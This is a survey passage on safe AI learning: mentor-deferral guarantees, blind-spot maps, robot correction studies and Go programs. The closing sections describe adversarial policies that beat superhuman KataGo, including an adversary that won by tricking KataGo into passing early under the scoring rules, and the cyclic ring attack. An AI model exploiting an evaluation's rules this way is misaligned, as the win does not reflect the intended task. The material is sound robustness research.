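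The probability of deferring depends on *expected information gain*, which is how far Mentee expects its beliefs to move if the mentor takes over. In a choice between two slot machines, the expected gain from one more pull falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of pulls already made. Mentee estimates the gain for mentored stretches of every length, because some facts show up only after several steps in a row. A stretch of m steps can add at most 1/(m(m+1)) to the probability of deferring. These limits sum to 1, and long stretches add little unless their expected gain is large.

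Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that, in the limit, the value of Mentee's policy is at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible. Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn. If its own policy earned less, it would notice and switch. Both proofs require that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that rewards far enough in the future hardly count.

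In an experiment, an approximation of Mentee acted in a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

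This test favored Mentee. Mentee started with a list of the kinds of objects a square could contain and a list of possible mentors that included the real one. The mentor was weak at finding rewards but perfect at avoiding traps, the combination that suits Mentee best. Given time, a random walker also visits every safe square it can reach, whereas a waiter who always works in the same corner of the kitchen would show a robot much less.

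Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is safe, but the actions it chooses itself may not be. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fall into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen.

### Checking an action against the mentor

Kosoy's guarantee also covers the agent's own actions. It applies in a simpler setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The advisor must never step into a trap, and in every state must have at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

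At regular intervals, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates. Cohen and colleagues summarise the rule as acting only where the agent has seen the mentor do the same, but it is slightly looser, because evidence from other states can also eliminate the hypotheses under which the advisor would never take the action.

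The agent learns from each delegation because its remaining hypotheses predict different actions by the advisor, so it eventually has no reason to ask. The proof bounds the agent's *regret*, the gap between its reward and that of the best possible policy. If the planning horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on total regret rises eightfold and the number of delegations roughly doubles. The agent discards hypotheses once they become very unlikely, so there is a small risk that it will discard the true one and act unsafely.

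*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers larger worlds where a state may never recur, so an agent can't collect a list of approved actions for each state. The paper's *pessimistic agent* ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the top ones until they cover a chosen share β of its belief, such as 95%. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward the policy gets under any of those models, then picks the policy with the highest score.

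To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's policy would do better in that world than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, or if that estimate has fallen to zero. As with Mentee, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and the rate at which it defers falls to zero.

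Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Suppose boiling water has never landed on a hand. One of the agent's models agrees with the true world until this happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, every observation is as likely under this model as under the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set that the agent plans for, so any plan that scalds someone is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent chooses another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan looks worthless.

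This resembles the try-everything argument, except that the imagined outcome is a disaster instead of a paradise. An agent that must be optimal in every possible world has to test each untried action in case it leads to paradise, while the pessimistic agent holds back in case the action leads to disaster. The designers don't need to describe the disaster or even think of it, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to represent.

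The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the doctored copy with 0.1%, the bound gives 99% assurance only with β = 0.99999. Having the mentor act for a long period before the agent takes over would help, because it raises the probability of the true model.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could drop as low as −L. Once it has come to expect good rewards, a novel plan could raise them only slightly but lower them a lot. With L = 100, a plan that gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 98% and −100 forever with probability 2% has a value of −1.02. When the best available plan has a value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.

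Mentors also take over at random, less and less often but for longer at a time. Under the schedule in the proof, with rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, random takeovers alone would fill about 19% of the agent's time after a million steps and about 3% after a billion. The agent can have several mentors, and in the long run it does at least about as well as the best of them on almost all steps. Unlike the 2020 result, this one gives a rate, with the number of exceptions among the first T steps growing only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The agent's own reward-seeking policy never triggers a simple unprecedented event before a mentor has triggered it.

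### How often an agent has to ask

The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent cover an unlimited future. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study what can be guaranteed over a fixed number of rounds, T. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so its probability of surviving all T rounds is the product of the payoffs. It never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the mentor's probability of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's.

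They assume that similar inputs call for similar actions, so that using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x instead changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. The agent's worst-case regret still goes to 1 if the fraction of rounds in which it asks the mentor shrinks as the number of rounds, T, grows. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to meet one.

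For example, the input could be the water level in the jug, on a scale from 0 to 1 divided into 10,000 narrow bands. In each band, one of the two actions, tilting or holding still, is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action varies unpredictably from band to band, so an answer about one band gives no information about the others.

Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 bands unexplored. In each of them it has to guess, as in the two-worlds argument about the tipped glass, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds overall. With L = 1, the average wrong guess carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000, because the bands are so narrow, but the agent's chance of surviving all of the wrong guesses is about 1 in 77,000.

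This is compatible with the pessimistic agent asking the mentor less and less often. Cohen and Hutter keep the world fixed as time goes on, so the agent eventually learns all it needs from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues divide the bands more finely as the number of rounds grows, so there is always too much left to learn. A Bayesian agent would have to give such intricate worlds low initial probabilities, and would need to be more pessimistic to be safe in them.

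The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, if the mentor always tilts below some water level and holds still above it, each answer narrows down that level, and the agent can transfer what it learns from one band to the next. Plaut and colleagues prove that if one of several measures of the class's complexity is finite (and, for one of them, if inputs don't cluster too tightly), both the regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks a question go to zero.

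Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and reduces it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor took the proposed action. Learning from the answers makes mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps the harm from each one small.

That model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't penalize the agent for missing better inputs that the mentor's actions might have led to. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) drops this simplification. In its setting, an action can permanently change the agent's state, there are infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent. The agent has to earn reward as well as stay safe. It is compared with a mentor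 who starts in the same state and acts separately, so if the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, every later step counts against it.

The agent can lose reward by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same state or by ending up in worse states, and the proof deals with both. An algorithm that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe, whatever the dangers are, must stay close to the mentor's behaviour wherever a deviation could have lasting effects, so it reaches similar states about as often as the mentor does. Under the same learnability conditions as before, the agent's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both go to zero.

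### What the agent takes over from its mentor

Except in Kosoy's work, all these guarantees use the mentor's performance as the benchmark, including the mentor's fatal errors. If a mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe each day, the chance of avoiding it for 1,000 days is about 37%. An agent that also survives with probability 37% has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. Similarly, the guarantee about unprecedented events no longer covers scalding a hand once the mentor has scalded one.

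The reward benchmark for Mentee, the pessimistic agent and the 2026 agent also depends on the agent's current position. If Mentee has entered a trap, it only has to do as well as the mentor would from inside it. Plaut and colleagues criticise such comparisons in their 2025 paper, and their own version with separate runs is an improvement for anyone worried about permanent damage.

The agent inherits the mentor's good habits, even those the mentor couldn't explain. Mixing bleach and descaler gives off chlorine gas. A waiter has probably never done it, because the occasion never arose, but might see nothing wrong if a robot did. Cohen and colleagues argue that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as dangerous. An overseer who blocks bad actions must be able to recognise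 the danger. If the mentor can do so, Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can outdo its mentor by making better use of what the mentor has revealed. In their example, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent sees both results and learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter suspect that the agent would have many chances to outdo human mentors this way, because people often miss patterns that their own experience supports with 99% confidence.

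If the mentor had never chosen heads, the guarantees would not require the agent to discover it. An agent that is cautious about anything unprecedented is as cautious about a better way to pour as it is about a disaster. Kosoy's agent does approach the best possible policy, but only because Kosoy assumes that the advisor occasionally takes a best action in every state. The agents of Plaut and colleagues are more limited. They learn only from the mentor's answers and never from rewards, so they have no way to look for anything better.

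Having several mentors reduces this loss. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has reason to avoid only what all its mentors avoid, so it can use a technique that only one of them knows. It can also adopt a dangerous habit that only one of them has, so adding a mentor for variety alone is risky.

These theorems all assume a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks and who behaves well in the states the agent reaches. The agents for general environments also need more computation than anyone can provide, because they consider every computable world or something close to it. Kosoy's agent avoids this by considering a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true.

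The similarity-based algorithms are less demanding in this respect, but Plaut and colleagues do not consider theirs ready for practical use. The number of questions depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, the 2025 bound for a million steps allows about 32,000 questions if a state takes one number to describe, and about 530,000 if it takes ten. A robot's camera image takes many thousands of numbers. Demonstrations collected beforehand could reduce the number of questions, though the current theorem does not include them.

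The agent also needs a measure of distance that reflects danger. In an example from the 2025 paper, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and a 3.1-millimetre one usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the distance between them has to be large. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state. A jug of clear syrup looks much like a jug of water, so a robot with only a camera would match it closely to an earlier question about water and pour without asking.

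## Simulated tests in which the blind spots are known

Blind spots are hard to study because nobody has a list of them, but researchers can create their own. They train an agent in one version of a game, change the game in a way the agent cannot perceive, and test which kinds of feedback reveal the states where its policy now fails. Because they made the change, they know what caused the errors and can count how many of the affected states each kind of feedback reveals. On a real road, they would know only about the errors that occurred.

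### The formal definition

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built such a test around their ambulance example. The agent learns a policy π in a simulator, then acts in a richer world where several different states s can produce the same observation o. An overseer who perceives everything judges the agent's actions. The function A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it is not. The observation o is a blind spot if

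A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one state s that looks like o.

Suppose the car can't tell an ambulance from a large white van, and its policy is to keep driving. That is right for the van but wrong for the ambulance, so "large white vehicle" is a blind spot even if 99 in 100 are vans. An agent that asks a mentor only about unfamiliar inputs would not ask here, just as it would not ask about the syrup that looks like water.

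More practice in the simulator cannot help, and retraining the policy on real roads could make the car pull over for every van. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and build a *blind-spot map*, which gives the probability that each observation is a blind spot. The car can then request help where the probability is high.

This definition covers only blind spots that come from features the agent lacks, and it takes the overseer's judgement as correct.

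### Two altered video games

In *Catcher*, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. During training, it earns more the closer the paddle is to the fruit horizontally. In the altered game, some of the fruit on the right side of the screen is bad. The agent now earns more for staying away from bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly under it. It can see where the fruit is but not whether it is bad.

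In *FlappyBird*, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. It gains 10 points for each pipe it passes, loses 10 for a crash and gains 0.1 whenever it flies high, so it learns to stay high and swoop down for the low gaps. In the altered game, some pipes are copper and others steel, but the agent cannot tell them apart. Copper pipes near the ground cause a strong wind, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near one and gains 0.1 for flying low.

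The overseer was also a program, trained in the altered game with every feature visible. The researchers made a strict version that accepted only the best action and a lenient one that flagged only serious mistakes. In *Catcher*, the lenient overseer flagged roughly the worst 5% of possible mistakes.

### From labels to a map

The researchers compared several ways of collecting the overseer's judgements:

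- **Corrections:** The agent plays, and the overseer interrupts unacceptable actions. If the overseer does not interrupt, the action counts as acceptable.
- **Demonstrations:** The overseer plays, and the agent works out what it would have done at each step. Any difference counts as a warning, although both actions might have been fine.
- **Reviewed demonstrations:** The overseer also goes back over the differences and judges whether the agent's action would have been acceptable.
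- **Random states:** The overseer judges the agent's action in states drawn at random. Ramakrishnan and colleagues include this for comparison, since no person would work that way.

The resulting labels often conflict. Nine encounters with vans and one with an ambulance could leave "large white vehicle" with nine approvals and one objection. A majority vote would label it safe, but by definition a single genuine objection makes it a blind spot. However, an objection that comes from an unreviewed demonstration may reflect only a difference in style.

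To build the map, the researchers proceed in three steps:

1. They combine the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm. It alternates between estimating which observations are blind spots and estimating how often safe and unsafe observations receive each label, until the two estimates settle. For corrections and reviewed demonstrations, the researchers add the rule that a safe observation never receives an objection.
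2. They train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict blind spots among observations without labels. Blind spots are rare, so they repeat those examples to balance the data.
3. They set aside 30% of the data to choose a cut-off probability, so that the share of observations above it matches the estimated share of blind spots.

The second step works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or, in *Catcher*, the side of the screen.

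### Which feedback finds the blind spots

The researchers scored each map by *F1*, which combines precision (the share of marked observations that are blind spots) with recall (the share of blind spots that the map marks). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose 100 of 1,000 observations are blind spots and a map marks 60, 45 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.45 and its F1 about 0.56. A map that marked nothing would classify 90% of these observations correctly but have an F1 of 0.

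For *Catcher* states without any labels, the scores were:

| Feedback | Strict overseer | Lenient overseer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Unreviewed demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Demonstrations did badly because the demonstrator avoids bad fruit, while an agent trained to stand under fruit goes right up to it. The demonstrations therefore lack the states near bad fruit that the agent reaches, and reviewing the demonstrations cannot add them.

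Corrections were much better than demonstrations only with the lenient overseer. A strict overseer interrupts at the first departure from the best action, which keeps the agent close to the path a demonstrator would have taken. A lenient one lets the agent drift until the situation is dangerous, so the labels come from those dangerous situations. Correcting a robot at every small error may therefore reveal little more about its blind spots than demonstrating the whole task.

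### How a map can do worse than no map

The researchers then had the agent play using its map, asking the overseer for the best action in every marked state. In *FlappyBird* with the lenient overseer, an agent that always asked scored 12.7 on average, and one that never asked scored −316. With the map from corrections, the agent asked at 14% of steps and scored −125, so it still ran into the 100-point penalty. With the map from reviewed demonstrations, it asked at 5% of steps and scored −373.

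The trouble starts well before the copper pipe, at a point where the demonstrator flies low and the agent would climb. In the review, the lenient overseer accepts climbing there, so the map treats these early states as safe. The agent then climbs without asking and reaches a height that no demonstration visited. Every label is correct, but the map has none from that height, so the agent gets no warning.

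Without the review, the agent scored −186 and asked at 23% of steps. It treated every difference from the demonstrator as a warning. The review removed the resulting false alarms, many of which kept the agent out of the region it knew nothing about.

This explains why the map failed to help, but not fully why the agent did worse than one that never asked for help. The published averages come without margins of error, so the gap between −373 and −316 could be chance. Or occasional help may have kept the bird from crashing, which gave it more time to collect penalties at the wrong height. Another risk, outside a game, is that people trust a map like this and stop watching.

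### Filling the gaps in corrections

In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) looked at what a map misses because corrections come before the danger. If a game starts with the paddle already close to a bad fruit, the map gives no warning.

To measure the effect, the researchers let the agent carry on into danger while the overseer only labelled its actions. The resulting map worked much better, but collecting data this way would be unsafe with a real robot. They used the corrected runs to learn how the game moves from one state to the next, and extended each objection a few steps forward, to states the agent would probably have reached. That worked about as well as the unsafe method, though it can wrongly mark some safe states. For the pouring robot, an objection to a steep tilt would also cover the overflow that the supervisor prevented.

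Adding corrections to 250 labels from demonstrations also improved the map and the agent's reward in *Catcher*.

The 2020 paper also tests a less skilled demonstrator, who picks any acceptable action instead of the best one. With 50,000 labels, the Dawid–Skene step classified 93% of observations correctly, up from 48% with the optimal demonstrator, and F1 on unlabelled states rose from 0.26 to 0.40. The less skilled demonstrator's choices produced more varied labels, which made safe and unsafe observations easier to separate.

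Yet the agent's reward in *Catcher* fell from 45 to −10. The algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were and set the cut-off too high, so the agent asked for help at 15% of steps instead of 29%. Results were much better when a third of the labels came from the best demonstrator, and were used to estimate that frequency, than when all of them came from the sloppy one. An agent can have better information about its blind spots and still act less safely if it asks for help too rarely.

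### When the human has blind spots too

All these overseers knew the best action everywhere. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) dropped that assumption. In its driving example, the agent has practised among cars and trucks but has never met an ambulance. The human recognises ambulances but is used to roads without large trucks. The real world contains both ambulances and large trucks, so somebody has to decide at each moment whether the human or the agent drives.

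Here the agent's sensors can register the important features, but the agent learned to ignore them because they made no difference in the simulator. To find these features, the researchers train a simple model to predict the human's actions in the demonstrations and check which features it uses. They then remove any that add nothing to what the agent already considers. Tree colour is excluded, even though trees are green in the simulator and red in the demonstrations, because it does not help predict the driving.

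Next, the researchers label the blind spots of both drivers. In simulator states, they treat the agent as the expert, so they label a human blind spot wherever the agent rates the predicted human action as much worse than its own. In demonstrated states, they attribute a disagreement to an agent blind spot if one of the newly found features, such as an ambulance, is present. Otherwise they attribute it to a human slip.

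The simulator supplies far more data than the human, which would make human blind spots look too common. The researchers correct for this by assuming that each world contains one driver's blind spots plus states that both can handle. If a third of simulator states are blind spots for the human and a third of demonstrated states are blind spots for the agent, they estimate that in the real world both can act in half of all states, only the agent in a quarter and only the human in a quarter. The calculation leaves out states where both are blind. Two random forests then estimate each driver's chance of being in a blind spot, and the driver with the lower chance acts, or the agent if there is a tie.

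The researchers tested this on a three-lane highway and in a version of *Catcher* where the agent ignored the fruit's size and the human had seen only blue fruit. In both, sharing control earned far more reward than leaving either the agent or the human in control alone, and almost as much as a hand-off rule trained directly in the real world. Without the feature selection, the red trees made every highway state look like a blind spot for the agent, so the human drove all the time.

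However, the "human" was again a trained program, and its gaps were chosen to complement the agent's. If neither driver has ever seen a level crossing, the method still has to hand control to one of them. The method also requires some sign of the missing feature. If a detector picks up only 30% of ambulances, the agent can learn to hand over control only for those.

### Finding blind spots in real people

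In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) gave human participants a known blind spot by making salt and sugar look the same in a mock kitchen. Participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then made 25 dishes from memory. They got about 24% of their actions wrong. Confusing salt with sugar accounted for 7 percentage points, and forgetfulness and other slips for the remaining 17.

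The researchers' program observed the actions and errors and had to infer which ingredients a person couldn't identify. It considered every combination of up to three of the 14 ingredient locations, 470 in total. With enough data, it picked exactly the right combination about 30% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a random guess. It also inferred that people at the salt's location most likely believed they were taking sugar.

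The program did this by estimating each person's rate of ordinary slips along with their blind spots. When the researchers fixed that rate at 1%, the program misclassified forgetfulness as additional blind spots. The distinction matters because practice can reduce forgetfulness, whereas the remedy for the blind spot about the salt is a label.

This experiment shows that the inference can work on messy human behaviour, but the program needed a complete description of the kitchen and the correct actions. It also studied people's blind spots and did not repeat the comparison between demonstrations and corrections. Real overseers would complicate that comparison because they react late, as the 2020 paper points out, so an agent may attach a correction to the wrong action. They may also miss errors that a simulated overseer would always catch. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate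 LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a way to measure how well people catch errors in language models' reasoning. Researchers insert errors at known steps of a written chain of reasoning, and participants have to notice that something is wrong and identify the step.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

A robot can also look for missing features by checking whether the features it knows can explain a person's guidance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) worked with a real robot arm that carries a cup to a table. The robot models a person's preferences as a weighted mix of features it knows, such as the cup's height above the table. If a person twists the cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, an ordinary learning method will interpret the twist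 as evidence about the person's preferred height.

The remedy is to estimate how well the known features explain each push. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual one. Its confidence is

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)),

where u is the actual push, u* the smallest sufficient one, k the number of dimensions of the push and λ a weight on human effort. If a person pushes with a force of 5 units where 4.9 would have been enough, the difference in the brackets is about 1. If 1 unit would have been enough, it is 24, and the confidence is about 24 times lower. The robot learns little from pushes with low confidence.

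In a study with 12 participants, the researchers told each person which aspect of the motion to correct, so the researchers knew when the robot lacked the relevant feature. In those tasks, the robot's behaviour was significantly closer to what was intended than with a method that trusted every push. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task.

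The robot has avoided drawing the wrong conclusion from the push, but it still hasn't learned that the cup's angle matters. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could either ignore guidance it can't explain or stop and ask what the person meant. Asking seems wiser when the push might be a warning, because ignoring it would discard the only evidence of the blind spot.

The check can also miss a gap when a known feature happens to fit the demonstration. In a separate test, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, some of their paths also avoided a laptop. From one of these paths alone, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence was lower when it used all 12 demonstrations, because other people had moved the arm straight past the laptop.

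Correlations therefore help one method and hinder the other. A blind-spot map can use a vehicle's colour to locate ambulances it cannot recognise, whereas the correlation involving the laptop hid the robot's missing feature. Bobu and colleagues expect missing features to be harder to detect in more flexible models, because a robot that can represent many possible goals will nearly always find one that fits a single correction. It would need many varied corrections to establish that no goal it can represent fits them all.

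## Go, StarCraft and Diplomacy with and without human games

Games come closest to a controlled comparison between agents trained on human play and agents trained without it. An agent can learn from records of human games or by *self-play*, playing against copies of itself, and a match between the two kinds of agent then shows which is stronger. But an agent that wins can still have blind spots, and researchers have found several in programs that play far better than any human.

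### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from human games through behaviour cloning. Its neural network learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from an online Go server, then improved through self-play. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported Lee's one win, in the fourth game. The turning point was his unexpected move in the middle of the board. According to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move, but its estimate of its chances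 of winning collapsed only about eight moves later.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it started from random play and learned only from self-play. Before each move, a *tree search* explored possible continuations, guided by a network that suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. The search usually found better moves than the network suggested, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network then guided the next searches. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

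That score does not isolate the effect of human games, because the network and the search were also new. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design purely to predict human moves. It predicted them better than the self-play network did, yet the self-play program beat it within a day of training. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which learned by the same method but started from human games. Master also used some hand-designed features, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of human games either.

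AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people play in the opening, used some of them for a while, and ended up preferring variants that were new to professionals. It mastered *ladders*, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn about them early. It was plainly free of some human habits, but self-play gives little evidence about whether it could handle the positions it no longer chose to enter.

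### Giving KataGo positions it would not have reached

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Its developer, Wu, originally trained it on self-play alone. It became far stronger than human players but poorly handled the *flying dagger*, a very complicated corner opening associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. A program that seldom enters such a sequence against itself gets little practice in it, but human opponents may play it at any time.

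The remedy was to add positions from human games and other outside sources to KataGo's training. According to the release notes, KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5 and 10% of the training data now involved such positions. Some served as starting positions, while others came with a hint, a potentially good but unexpected move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo still played both sides and learned from the results, so it was not trained to imitate bad human moves in the records.

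According to the notes, the new networks might be slightly weaker in pure self-play, perhaps because they also had to learn shapes that seldom arise there. The hope was that they would do better against other opponents. An engineer who judged them only by matches against earlier versions might have considered the extra coverage a mistake.

In a post for Jane Street, the trading firm behind the early work on KataGo, the program's developer describes a more extreme version of this approach, a week of training devoted largely to a single problem called Igo Hatsuyoron 120. The problem comes from a Japanese collection of 1713, and many players consider it the hardest ever composed. It contains strange shapes and huge fights in which one early choice can matter a hundred moves later. Earlier programs misjudged it almost completely.

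About 70% of the games started from the problem. A sixth of these began at its original position, and the rest began at positions from human solution attempts and from lines that KataGo itself had favoured early in the week. The training did not indicate which moves people believed to be best, but KataGo still rediscovered most of the surprising human tactics, including a very odd move called the guzumi, which it found only in the last few days. It also found new moves that changed the result from a 3-point win for Black in the best human line to a win for White, probably by 2. The developer did not try training from the original position alone, so it is unclear whether the human variations were necessary.

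Human analysts then found gaps in the specially trained program. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) describes a sequence in which White plays two familiar moves in reverse order. A later version of KataGo had apparently not explored this sequence much, and about half of a set of self-play games starting from it contained mistakes. More search did not reliably reduce them. After further training that included these games, the program did far better but still made some errors. The analysts found the gap because they tried a move order that KataGo was unlikely to choose.

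### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for such gaps automatically. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

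An adversary that starts from random play loses nearly every game to a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved, and finally against KataGo with deeper search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this by forbidding such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, and this one found a different weakness.

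The second adversary uses the *cyclic attack*. It gets KataGo to build a closed ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

When the patched KataGo played without search, the adversary won all 1,048 games. Against the ordinary version, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 *visits* per move, where a visit is one step of the tree search. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. More search helped, but not enough to make up for the network's misjudgement of the ring.

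The adversary is a weak player that human amateurs beat. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and learned the attack without computer assistance. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot started with nine extra stones. A professional with that advantage would normally be almost certain to beat any opponent.

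### Why self-play missed it

Both sides in self-play evaluate the safety of groups in the same way. If the network rates a ring as safe, the side that owns it does not defend it and the other side does not attack it. Rings in real danger are therefore rare in the training games, and the network has little chance to learn the many different kinds. An opponent who always aims for rings takes KataGo into positions that its training data barely cover.

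Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a *Nash equilibrium*. In a game like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an opponent cannot exploit an equilibrium strategy. But actual training samples only a tiny part of a game with roughly 10^172 possible states, and the networks have to generalise to the rest. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find. A copy of the same player is unlikely to discover the ones that remain.

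Separately trained programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman, and people have beaten several other programs with cyclic attacks. These programs had similar networks and similar training, so either could have been responsible. KataGo's developer suspected the *convolutional* design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might evaluate large groups by a rule that works only for smaller ones.

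Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*) tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With a lot of search, the program played at roughly the level of top professionals, but an adversary adapted to it still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. That makes self-play a more likely cause, although a general weakness of neural networks could also explain the result.

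Human games might not have closed the gap, since such rings are presumably rare in them too. People can cope with a ring they haven't seen before because they have learned to count liberties, and they can count a ring's liberties as they would any other group's.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players reported other kinds of ring-shaped group. *Early adversarial training*, a page by the researchers who developed the attack, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

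The researchers then resumed training the adversary against the defended network. The adversary moved the ring from a corner to the middle of one side and started winning again. The results in the table come from that page, from Tseng and colleagues, and from the accompanying website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
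| 2022, before the defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 6% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The rising figures show that KataGo's defence failed to carry over to new kinds of ring, even though a person would find these variants much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The figures are not evidence that the defence was getting worse, because the later adversaries also had more training.

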